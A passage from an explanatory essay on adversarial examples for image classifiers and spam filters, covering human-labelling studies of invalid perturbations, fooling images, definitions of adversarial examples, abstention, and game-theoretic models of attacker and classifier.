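Such pictures lie far from their originals, so they do not show whether the same failure occurs within the usual budgets. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple case in which it does. Suppose a digit classifier first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. If the original picture is purely black and white, changing its pixels by less than 0.5 cannot affect the classifier, so by the standard measure it is extremely robust.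 But an attacker with a budget of 0.4 can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new stroke at 0.4. A person may now read a different digit, while the classifier's first step restores the original. The paper shows a 1 and a 4 that become identical after this step.

This kind of attack meets the conditions for a deception, since the classifier is wrong about the submitted input and a person is right. As in the attack on the hundred-bit rule, the right answer changes while the output stays the same. But an experimenter who scores the output against the original label will record a success for the classifier.

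Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show why no budget avoids the difficulty. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives a particular picture a different true class. If the budget ε is below ε*, every permitted change preserves the true class, but the classifier may still err on larger harmless changes, such as a shift or a new background. If ε is above ε*, a classifier that gives the same label to every permitted version of the picture must be wrong about the version whose true class has changed. The value of ε* also varies from picture to picture. A small change can erase a small object, so a single budget for a whole dataset is likely to be too large for some pictures and too small for others.

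A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true classes if every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. With such a distance, a program could classify a new picture perfectly by copying the label of the nearest labelled one. This argument rules out a perfect substitute for human judgement but leaves room for useful imperfect ones, because experimenters who reuse labels need the distance to be reliable only near each picture.

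Salamati and colleagues asked people instead of using the substitute. Their program proposes up to 20 altered pictures at a time, a person picks those that look closest to the original, and the program makes its next batch more like the chosen ones. It took around ten rounds of choices to find a picture that the classifier mislabelled. The method also worked against networks trained to resist L∞ attacks, and different people made similar choices. However, it is much too slow for scoring a leaderboard, and it relies on people judging resemblance, when pictures that look alike usually, but not always, belong to the same class.

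### Asking people about the altered digits

To find out how often small changes alter the right answer, Tramèr and colleagues made attacks without using a classifier. Their program took a test digit and searched the training set for the most similar picture of a different digit, trying small rotations and shifts of each. It then altered the test digit's pixels to bring it closer to that picture, within the budget. For the L0 version, it grouped the differing pixels into clusters and copied only as many clusters as seemed necessary to change the digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the L∞ budget.

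Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the picture agreed on a digit other than the original.

| Budget | Program | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (median of 25 pixels changed in the successes) | 55% | not reported |
| L∞ of 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. The gap between 37% and 88% shows how much the result depends on the attacker's skill, so it is better to read the program's figures as lower bounds on what is possible within the budgets.

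The researchers then ran several classifiers on the successful pictures. On the L0 pictures, an undefended network matched the new human label 80% of the time, but a network defended against L0 attacks matched it only 38% of the time. On the L∞ pictures with a budget of 0.3, the undefended network matched the label on 33% and the adversarially trained one on none. The L∞ figures come from only about twenty pictures, but every defended classifier did worse than the undefended one under each of the three automated attacks, so the pattern is unlikely to be a sampling accident.

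The clearest example is a network mathematically proven to keep the correct label for at least 87% of the MNIST test digits under any change within an L∞ budget of 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, it matched the original labels 96% of the time, above the guaranteed rate. It matched the labels that people gave the altered digits only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%), and only 12% of the time for digits altered by hand. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the label stays the same, and for many of these pictures the label should have changed.

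A smaller budget removes most of the class-changing pictures from the test. But Tramèr and colleagues found that even training with budgets below 0.1 made networks more likely to miss class changes produced by perturbations of 0.3 or 0.4. The networks' tendency to ignore changes extended beyond the budgets used in training, although their resistance to ordinary attacks did not.

Such networks can still score 99% on unaltered digits, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to the tidiness of the data. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so crude features predict the class better than they would in ordinary handwriting. An 8, for example, tends to have many bright pixels, and a count of pixels above 0.5 hardly changes under small perturbations. A network can rely on that count without losing accuracy on the test set, even though an image with many bright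 pixels need not be an 8. When the researchers also rotated and shifted the training digits, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

MNIST is an unusually easy target because a little ink can turn one digit into another. The evidence for photographs is more scattered. Tramèr and colleagues pasted a pineapple over a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph, then added random noise of the same L2 size to the original. The pineapple plainly changed the correct label, but the noise was imperceptible. They also cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 pictures, and warn that defences aimed at 32/255 may be trying to resist changes that are too large. Robust accuracy falls steeply over that range. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in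 Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one small network design had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Some of the failures at 32/255 probably shouldn't count as network errors, because changes that large can also mislead people.

### How much of the error is the classifier's own

The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is far smaller, and for years most researchers assumed it was safe. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) came to doubt this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They were investigating why the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the time was only 71%, when ordinary networks label nearly all the pictures correctly.

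They first asked whether larger networks and more data would close the gap. They adversarially trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures from several image generators. They then fitted formulas to the results. For artificial pictures as good as real ones, one of these formulas is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the loss (a mixture of loss on ordinary and attacked pictures), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. A, B, α, β and E are constants that the fit supplies. As N and D grow, the two fractions shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E, which no amount of scaling removes. A further term raises the loss when the artificial pictures are poor, and the formula predicted results fairly well for two generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the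 fit.

The formulas indicated that earlier record-setting networks were too large for their training data. By rebalancing the two, Bartoldson and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 73.71%, with 93.68% on unaltered pictures. The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Even matching people, who also score about 90% by the study's estimate, would take some 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The record-setting network took a little over 10²¹. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude is uncertain, particularly because all the networks were of one family, but nothing since has contradicted the prediction that progress would be slow. The highest figure in Bunzel's comparison of July 2026, whose entries run to 2024, is 75.28%, for a network called MeanSparse. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026)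 still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first. By either comparison, the record has risen by less than two points.

To find out what caused the plateau, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the altered versions of the 2,629 test pictures, out of 10,000, on which AutoAttack, the standard battery of four attacks, had made their best network fail. Three members of the research team labelled these altered pictures and rated their confidence as low or high, and the language model GPT-4 served as a fourth labeller. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the pictures were invalid adversarial examples, meaning that they no longer deserved their original label. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label. One altered picture of a horse, for instance,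 no longer looks like a horse to people.

If a picture of a horse is altered so that people see something else, and the network gives the same answer as they do, the attacker has not deceived the network in the sense used here. Either the network is right, or the people trusted to judge the picture are wrong too. The benchmark counts the network's answer as an error in both cases.

However, the other 1,902 pictures that the network got wrong, 72% of its failures, still showed their original class well enough to pass the test. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid pictures from the benchmark, the network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49% and their estimate for people rose from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stayed at about 17 points.

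The study's explanation of the plateau is weaker than its evidence that invalid pictures exist. It used only three labellers, and they were not very independent because they came from the team that built the network, as the paper partly concedes. People also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of the same 2,629 pictures, although their average accuracy was 25% higher on those. So perhaps a third of the human shortfall comes from photographs that are hard to make out at 32 pixels across, rather than from the attack. The agreement between a predicted limit near 90% and a human score of 90.46% could be a coincidence, because the formulas contain no information about which pictures people can recognise.

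The labellers saw only the altered pictures on which the network had failed, so the human score also assumes that people would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly. Tramèr and colleagues' experiment shows why those unseen pictures matter. If an attack turned a cat into something that people would call a dog, and the network still answered "cat", the benchmark counted the answer as correct when it should have counted it as an error. There may be few such pictures at 8/255, but each one inflates the network's robust accuracy.

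## Why are meaningless inputs usually left out?

An attacker who ignores every limit on distance doesn't need to start from a genuine picture or submit one that shows anything. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made "fooling images" that look to people like television static or abstract patterns, and found that networks labelled many of them as familiar things with near certainty. Many definitions of an adversarial example exclude these images, although a network that is 99.99% confident that static is a digit seems to be making some kind of mistake.

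### How to make a fooling image

Nguyen and colleagues mostly used an evolutionary algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection. For each class, their program kept the picture that had received the network's highest confidence so far. At each step, it made random changes to one of these pictures and ran the network on the result. The new picture replaced the kept picture for any class in which it scored higher. The search needed only the network's confidence scores and didn't have to start from a genuine picture.

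The program changed pictures either by altering pixels independently, starting from random noise, or by altering a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position. The formulas tend to produce symmetry and repetition.

A network that read MNIST digits with less than 1% error was easy to fool, whether the pictures were made by altering single pixels or by using formulas. Within 50 rounds of altering pixels, the network classified unrecognisable pictures as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. An ImageNet network was harder to fool. After 20,000 rounds of altering pixels, its median confidence across 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, though pictures for 45 classes had reached 99%. When formulas were used instead, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, similar to the network's confidence on natural photographs. The same network mislabelled 42.6% of genuine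 test photographs.

The patterns contained features of the classes the network assigned to them. The picture it labelled "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, and can leave out the rest of the object. Extra copies of a feature often raised the network's confidence, which usually fell a little when the researchers removed some of them. Some features also worked on other networks. A second ImageNet network of the same design, trained from different random starting values, gave the same label to 64.4% of the pictures, but both networks were at least 99% confident on only 6.1%.

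### Why the network is so confident

A digit classifier has ten labels, and their probabilities must add up to 1. It has no label for "not a digit", so it has to label an image of static as some digit. It doesn't have to be confident, though, since it could give each digit a probability of 10%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that common networks do the opposite when the numbers in the input become large enough. A classifier with two classes shows why. It multiplies the input by one list of weights to get a score s₁ for the first class, and by another list to get s₂ for the second. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

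confidence in class 1 = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Suppose that for some piece of noise, the score s₁ is 0.1 larger than the score s₂, so the classifier is nearly undecided. If we multiply every number in the input by α, both scores and the gap between them grow by the same factor.

| α | Gap between the scores | Confidence in class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 73.1% |
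| 50 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 99.995% |

The noise has moved further from the boundary between the classes, and the classifier's confidence depends only on that distance. The noise doesn't resemble class 1 any more than it did before.

The proof extends this to networks built from ReLUs, components that replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. As α grows, the input eventually stays in one region, where the constants become negligible and the argument is the same as for two classes. The confidence approaches 1 for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical weights in that region. Hein and colleagues consider identical weights hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

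Pixels have a maximum value, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to pictures. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how far they had to scale random noise before a network became 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network that reads digits, 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and 28.1 for one that reads house numbers. They then cut every value back to the permitted range to make the scaled noise valid pictures again. Each network still classified at least 98.7% of these pictures with more than 95% confidence.

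Being forced to choose a class doesn't by itself explain this. Hein and colleagues also analysed an older design, the radial basis function network. Its scores depend on the distance from the input to each training example. When the input is far from all of them, every score approaches zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability near 1/K. This classifier also has to choose, but its low confidence shows that the choice is a guess.

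### Two definitions, three inputs

Petersen and Zech exclude fooling images explicitly. In their two-class setting the ground truth g is +1, −1, or 0 for an input that is irrelevant or nonsensical, while the classifier f can only output +1 or −1. An input x' is an adversarial example to x, with budget ε, if

1. x' is within ε of x;
2. g(x) · g(x') > 0;
3. f(x) = g(x) and f(x') ≠ g(x').

The product in the second line is positive only when x and x' belong to the same real class. If x' is meaningless, g(x') is 0, so the product is 0 and x' doesn't qualify as an adversarial example. Without that line, any meaningless input near a correctly labelled x would qualify, because f never outputs 0 and so f(x') would always differ from g(x').

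Meng and Chen's extra label for unlikely inputs, written ⊥, has the opposite effect. An ordinary classifier cannot output ⊥, so it disagrees with g on every input that people would reject. These inputs count as adversarial examples because the definition requires only a disagreement outside the task's natural data. Meng and Chen intend this result, and they name the lack of an option to reject as one of two reasons why classifiers mislabel adversarial examples.

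Suppose a digit reader outputs "3" for each of three inputs. We can extend Petersen and Zech's rule to ten classes by requiring x and x' to show the same digit.

| Input | Human judgement | Petersen and Zech | Meng and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | No digit | Not adversarial | Adversarial |
| Photograph of a tiger | No digit | Not adversarial | Adversarial |
| A 7 with a slight crafted perturbation | 7 | Adversarial, if the reader got the original right | Adversarial |

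Whether an input is "meaningless" depends on the task. Anyone can recognize the tiger in the photograph, but the digit reader has no label for it. Meng and Chen's formal definition is also wider than their stated aim of covering inputs that an attacker generated to fool the classifier. The photograph would satisfy the definition even if a zoo visitor uploaded it by accident.

An off-distribution input, one that the task's data would almost never include, is not necessarily meaningless. Petersen and Zech's panda photograph with crafted noise added is off-distribution, and so is pure noise, but g is "panda" for the altered photograph and 0 for the pure noise.

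Altered photographs like this one matter a great deal to their theory. Petersen and Zech point out that a classifier that always outputs the more probable label on the task's own data would have no adversarial examples if every other input were nonsense. Under their definition, then, an attacker can deceive such a classifier only with inputs that are off-distribution but still meaningful.

Meng and Chen's ⊥ blurs the distinction between meaningless and unlikely inputs, because it stands for "unlikely". For example, MNIST contains nothing like Peng and colleagues' dark grey 7 on a light grey background, yet anyone can read it. If the judges decide which digit the image shows, g is 7. If they instead decide whether it looks like the task's data, g is ⊥, and a classifier that reads the 7 correctly has made an error. Petersen and Zech's label for nonsense avoids this odd result.

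### Is there a right answer to miss?

Peng and colleagues give a common reason for the exclusion: people find unrecognisable images hard to label, so there is no ground truth. This is convincing for borderline pictures but not for plain static. Nguyen and colleagues found that people could often see why the network had chosen a label once they knew the label, so whether the "baseball" is meaningless may depend on what the judge has been told. But people would probably agree that static shows no digit more readily than they agree about some handwritten 4s and 9s.

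A better version of the argument is that none of the answers the classifier can give is right for static. A classifier that must label every image as a digit will be wrong on every piece of static, however good its training, so all such classifiers would have a 100% error rate on static, and we couldn't use that rate to rank them.

This also affects whether the reader has been deceived. A deception requires a trusted judge who would have given the right answer. For static, the judge's only right answer is "no digit", which the reader cannot give. A judge forced to pick a digit would also be guessing, so a fair comparison gives both the same options. If neither may refuse, the choice of label does not seem to be a deception, although 99.99% confidence is still a fault, because the reader could have reported 10% for every digit. If both may refuse, the judge refuses, and a reader that outputs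 "3" has been deceived.

Meaningless inputs are also left out because they need a different remedy. A classifier should label an altered 7 as "7", but it should reject static. *MagNet* therefore has two parts, a detector and a reformer. The detector uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to copy its input through a simpler internal description. Because the autoencoder is trained only on genuine data, it copies genuine digits well and unfamiliar pictures badly. The detector rejects a picture that differs from its copy by more than a threshold, which Meng and Chen set so that the detector rarely rejects genuine digits. The reformer gives the classifier the copy instead of the picture, in the hope that copying has removed a small perturbation.

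### Locks and voice assistants

Excluding meaningless inputs looks hardest to defend when an attacker can gain something from them. Gilmer and colleagues' example of an unconstrained attacker is a thief with a stolen phone, who would show the camera static if that unlocked the phone. Nguyen and colleagues did not test any real lock, but they raise the possibility that white noise could replace a face, a fingerprint or a voice, and that bystanders might not realise an attack was happening. Hidden voice commands, which people hear as noise but a voice assistant transcribes as instructions, raise the same worry, as does meaningless text given to chatbots. In all these cases, an input that means nothing to people may suit the attacker better than a meaningful one.

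These cases are a strong objection to ignoring meaningless inputs, but a weaker one to Petersen and Zech's definition. A face lock has two classes, "owner" and "not the owner", and static belongs to the second. The value of g for static is therefore −1, not 0, so static is not meaningless for this task. Let x be a piece of static that the lock correctly refuses, and x' a slightly altered version that opens it. Both belong to the class "not the owner", so the product is positive and x' is an adversarial example. A voice assistant likewise has a correct response to noise, which is to do nothing.

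A meaningless input has a right answer only if the classifier has an answer for inputs that fit none of its other classes. The digit reader on its own has no such answer. But if a bank uses it to read cheques, the bank's system should reject a cheque with static on it, so the system as a whole has a right answer even though the digit reader does not.

### Letting the classifier abstain

If a digit classifier can abstain, it has a correct response to static, and researchers can count any other response as an avoidable error. They also need a rule for abstentions on meaningful inputs. Meng and Chen count an abstention as wrong on a natural input of the task but as correct on any adversarial example, even an altered 7 that anyone could read.

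It is reasonable not to count an abstention as a deception, since in ordinary language someone who says "I don't know" has not been deceived, but this leaves out attackers who want the classifier to abstain. For example, a driver who sprays a number plate to make it unreadable hopes that the speed camera will fail to produce a number, so he succeeds if the classifier abstains on anything odd.

One way to build in abstention is to train a network on fooling images as an extra class. Nguyen and colleagues did this, then repeatedly made new fooling images for the retrained network and added them to the class. This failed for digits. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and the search still found new ones that fooled the network with 99.99% confidence. It worked better for ImageNet, where a single round lowered the network's median confidence in new fooling images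 from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network may have learned to detect how the pictures were made more than whether they meant anything. It put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, which people had bred with the same kind of formula, in the extra class.

The other common method is to abstain whenever the confidence is below a threshold. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes this method in its account of Hein and colleagues' work. The method is weak because, by the theorem, an attacker who can scale an input without limit can exceed any threshold below 100%.

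Hein and colleagues tried to repair the confidence itself. They mixed noise pictures z into the training data and minimised

average loss on genuine data + λ · average over z of [ max log c(u), over all u within ε of z ]

where c(u) is the network's highest confidence for any class on the picture u, and λ sets the weight of the second term. For each noise picture, the program searches nearby for the version that makes the network most confident, then trains the network to be unsure about it. This is adversarial training applied to noise, with an L∞ budget of 0.3. The table gives results for a digit reader, with the threshold set so that it accepts 95% of genuine digits.

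| Input | Accepted after ordinary training | Accepted after training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Small grey photographs | 0.3% | 0% |
| Handwritten letters | 37.4% | 31.3% |
| Random noise, smoothed | 0% | 0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 4.2% |
| Digits altered to cause errors | 99.2% | 78.2% |

The grey photographs are the closest inputs here to the tiger, and even the ordinary digit reader rejects nearly all of them. It also rejects all the random noise, but accepts every piece of noise that an attack has altered. As with small perturbations, deliberate changes have a measurably different effect from random ones. Letters are harder to reject, perhaps because an O or an I can look like a digit.

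Training on noise removes most of the errors on altered noise and raises the error on genuine digits only from 0.51% to 0.66%. It helps much less with altered digits, which supports the view that meaningless inputs and perturbed ones need partly different remedies. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs, accepted 81.8% of the random noise, and training on noise reduced this to zero. But it had almost no effect on photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. The network accepted 71.5% of them before and 71.1% after. Hein and colleagues looked for altered noise only within the distance used in training, so their test doesn't show what would happen with patterns like the evolved starfish.

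A network could instead learn to estimate how probable each input is, so that its label can be disregarded when the input is improbable. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues hoped that models able to do this would be harder to fool, but the models of the time could not handle images as large as ImageNet's. By 2018, two papers had reported that such models can assign high probability to inputs from outside their training data. Hein and colleagues cited these papers and, for that reason, chose to change how the classifier is trained.

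### Bird, bicycle or abstain

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed the most ambitious plan for scoring abstention, a public contest. Defenders would submit a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would receive its full code and parameters and could submit any picture. A single confident mistake would break the defence, and the first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

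With no limit on distance, an attacker's picture has no original label to reuse, so people had to judge each one. A picture counted only if at least three judges saw it and all of them were certain it showed one of the two things and not the other. The object also had to fill at least half of the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and could not be a drawing, toy or sculpture. These rules excluded ambiguous pictures that attackers and defenders might otherwise have argued about. A defender who still disagreed with the judges could appeal to a review board.

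Defenders' classifiers could abstain on any attacker's picture without penalty. To stop them from abstaining on everything, the organisers required each classifier to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. Brown and colleagues wanted classifiers that never make confident mistakes, and they compare abstaining to a home assistant asking for confirmation when the recipient of a private message is unclear.

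The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge would have ignored fooling images, which are meaningless pictures that a classifier confidently labels as objects. According to Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a defence is broken if it confidently labels as a bird something that the judges unanimously call a bicycle. A classifier that labelled static "bird" with 99.99% confidence would therefore have lost nothing, even though it was free to abstain. The organisers could easily have included such pictures. Their questionnaire asked whether a picture contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle, and judges could answer "definitely no" to both. If all the judges did so, the picture would be as unambiguous as any photograph of a bird, and the right response would be to abstain.

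Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up against three fixed attacks. On the project's GitHub page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, they announced that the contest would begin once defenders had conclusively solved the warm-up. There seems to be no published record of the contest starting. One of Google Brain's own baseline networks, entered in October 2018, scored 98.8% on one of the listed tests and 2.5% on another, even though the scoring let it skip a fifth of the pictures.

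## How does the contest between attacker and classifier work as a game?

The bird-and-bicycle contest never opened, but its rules would have settled who moved first, what the attacker knew and what counted as winning. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, likewise defines a game by its players, the moves open to each, what each knows when moving, and a payoff for every combination of moves. The players here are the attacker and the classifier, which stands for the people who build it. The attacker's move is a way of altering inputs, and the classifier's move is a rule for labelling them. The players' information and payoffs vary more from one published version of the game to the next, and they largely determine who wins.

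### The spammer and the filter

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues analysed spam filtering as a game, which they believed nobody had done systematically before. Their filter classifies each email by its words. The spammer can alter spam, but not other people's legitimate mail. They ran experiments and scored both sides.

| Outcome | Filter | Spammer |
|---|---|---|
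| Spam blocked | +1 | 0 |
| Spam delivered | −1 | +20 |
| Legitimate mail delivered | +1 | 0 |
| Legitimate mail blocked | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 0 |

Each word the spammer adds or replaces carries a penalty of 1, so making more than 20 changes to an email is never worthwhile. The filter's penalty for blocking legitimate mail is large because losing a personal email may be disastrous, while a stray advertisement is a nuisance. The general version of the game also penalizes the filter for every feature it measures. Reading a word takes almost no effort, but in counter-terrorism, another proposed application, measurements can require many staff and expensive equipment.

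The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, the usual choice for spam at the time. It scores each word by the logarithm of how many times more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, then blocks the email if the scores add up to more than a threshold. A word ten times as common in spam scores about 2.3, and a word ten times as common in legitimate mail scores about −2.3. If an advertisement exceeds the threshold by 6, adding three words that score −2.3 will get it delivered, which takes 3 from the spammer's payoff and adds 20.

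The spammer's best response is the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, or no change if that set costs more than it would earn. When all words cost the same, the spammer starts by adding the words that lower the total most. When costs differ, the search becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly, so Dalvi and colleagues used a close approximation.

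Then the filter replies. Builders who know the spammer's costs and reasoning can work out what the spammer would turn each advertisement into. They replace the old probability that a spam email reads x' with a new one:

P_A(x' | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would turn into x'

An email padded with innocent words now looks suspicious, because spammers would have turned many advertisements into that same email. An email that resembles spam looks less suspicious than before, because a spammer would have disguised it.

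Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. These are the results for the smallest penalty.

| Spammer's method | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the filter that anticipates the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not reported |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

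Adding words to the advertisements got all of them past the ordinary filter. The filter that anticipated this did about as well against padded spam as the ordinary one had done against unaltered spam. It blocked no legitimate emails, while the ordinary one had blocked two.

A result this good depends on what each side knew. The spammer acted as if the filter's builders had not considered spammers, while the builders knew the spammer's exact plan and moved last. Dalvi and colleagues admit that neither side is likely to have complete information in practice, though each could probably make a rough guess. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected to the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and worked out efficient ways for an attacker to learn enough about a linear filter to get past it.

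### The formula behind adversarial training

Research on images has mostly used a simpler game. The budget ε replaces the spammer's costs, so that a change is free up to ε and forbidden beyond it. The game is also zero-sum, which means that whatever one side loses, the other gains. In the notation used earlier for the loss J, the parameters θ and the perturbation η, the builder's problem is

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖η‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + η, y) ]

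It is easiest to read from the inside out.

- J(θ, x + η, y) is the loss on the altered picture, with the original picture's label y still counting as correct.
- The max is the attacker's move. For each picture, the attacker picks the permitted perturbation that makes the loss largest.
- E is the average over labelled pictures (x, y) from the task's data. It includes every picture, so the attacker attacks all of them.
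- The min is the builder's move, a choice of parameters that makes this average as small as possible.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) traces many later training methods to a paper by Madry and colleagues that used this formula. Adversarial training approximates the formula's solution by alternating between the two players. A program takes a few training pictures at a time and alters each one in several small gradient steps that raise the loss, bringing the picture back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. It then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered pictures and moves on to the next few. The one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues is a version of the attacker's half that needs less computation.

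For a deep network nobody can solve the attacker's half exactly, but for a linear classifier it takes only a line or two, as Godbout, Mercier and Raparthy (2021), in *IFT 6756*, a set of lecture notes, show. Let the labels be +1 and −1 and the score be w·x, the sum of each weight times its feature. The classifier is right when y(w·x) is positive. Here the one-step method is the attacker's best move, and it lowers this quantity by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. With the usual loss for such classifiers, the formula becomes

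min over w of E [ log(1 + exp(ε·Σ|wᵢ| − y(w·x))) ]

The max is gone, so the builder has an ordinary minimisation to solve, with a penalty on every weight. Suppose a feature averages 0.1 in class +1 and −0.1 in class −1, and ε is 0.25. A weight of 1 on this feature raises the average of y(w·x) by 0.1 but allows the attacker to lower it by 0.25. If the feature is independent of the others, the classifier does better without it.

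### The other discriminator

The classifier is the discriminator in this contest, but its job differs from that of the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains one network, the generator, to make realistic pictures. A second network, the discriminator, receives a mix of generated pictures and real photographs and tries to tell them apart. Ideally, the generated pictures become so realistic that the discriminator can do no better than guess.

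For the altered panda, a GAN's discriminator should output "not genuine", whereas the classifier should output "panda". The classifier can be right without detecting the tampering, and an attacker gains nothing from a picture that looks perfectly genuine if the classifier still labels it correctly. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction, although its game also has a generator. That generator alters existing pictures within a budget, and the classifier has to give each altered picture its original label rather than separate genuine pictures from generated ones. The detector in *MagNet* rejects unfamiliar pictures, so it is closer to a GAN's discriminator than the classifier behind it is.

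### Who moves first

In the minimax formula the max is inside the min, so the attacker chooses η after seeing θ. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before replying. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models spam filtering this way, with the email provider as leader and the spammer as follower. This model is pessimistic, because email providers do not publish full descriptions of their filters. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012), both sides move at once, so neither sees the other's choice.

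Gilmer and colleagues explain that the classifier has a large advantage if the attacker has to move first. If the attacker's method of altering pictures doesn't depend on the classifier, it produces a fixed distribution of pictures, and the classifier's builders can train on samples from it. Several research groups built detectors that recognised adversarial examples by their statistics, which works as long as the attacker ignores the detector. Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks to get past them and broke many of the detectors. Gilmer and colleagues think researchers might have avoided this cycle by stating who moves first.

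Madry and colleagues accepted the harder position by issuing public challenges in which anyone could try to defeat their trained networks. By early 2021, according to Godbout and colleagues, the best attacks had reduced the digit network's accuracy from 98.8% to 89.3% and the CIFAR-10 network's from 87.3% to 45.8%.

Some attackers know something about the classifier without being able to see it. Some can only submit inputs and look at the answers, perhaps a limited number of times. Others know only the general type of network they face, which is the case Bose and colleagues study. An attacker with so little information is nearly in the position of moving at the same time as the classifier.

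### Two disguises and two rules

A small game shows how much the order of moves can matter. A smuggler has two disguises for a suitcase, and a customs officer has two rules for deciding which suitcases to open. Disguise A always gets past rule 1 and never gets past rule 2. Disguise B gets past rule 2 half the time and never gets past rule 1. The table gives the smuggler's probability of success, which the officer wants to minimize.

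| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise A | 1 | 0 |
| Disguise B | 0 | 1/2 |

Suppose the smuggler must choose first and the officer learns the choice of disguise. The officer uses rule 2 against A and rule 1 against B, so the smuggler's probability of success is 0.

If the officer must commit to one rule and the smuggler finds out which, disguise A beats rule 1 every time, while disguise B beats rule 2 half the time. The officer therefore commits to rule 2, the smuggler chooses B, and the smuggler succeeds with probability 1/2.

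If neither sees the other's choice, both do best to be unpredictable. Let the smuggler use A with probability p. The smuggler then succeeds with probability p against rule 1 and (1 − p)/2 against rule 2. The officer would like to use whichever rule gives the lower figure, so the smuggler raises the lower one as far as possible by making them equal:

p = (1 − p)/2, which gives p = 1/3

The smuggler now succeeds with probability 1/3 against either rule. If the officer uses rule 1 with probability q, disguise A succeeds with probability q and disguise B with probability (1 − q)/2. The officer minimizes the larger of these probabilities by also choosing q = 1/3, which makes both equal to 1/3. So the smuggler can guarantee a success rate of 1/3, and the officer can prevent a higher one.

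The officer could even announce the odds. A smuggler who knows that the officer uses rule 1 one time in three, but not which rule applies today, still succeeds with probability 1/3. The officer does worse only if the smuggler can predict the actual rule. Rule 1 would be a terrible rule to use every time, but it is useful in the mixture because without it disguise B would work half the time.

If each player only replies to the other's last move, they will cycle through the same moves. The smuggler answers rule 1 with A, the officer answers A with rule 2, the smuggler switches to B, and the officer returns to rule 1.

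### Does the contest settle down?

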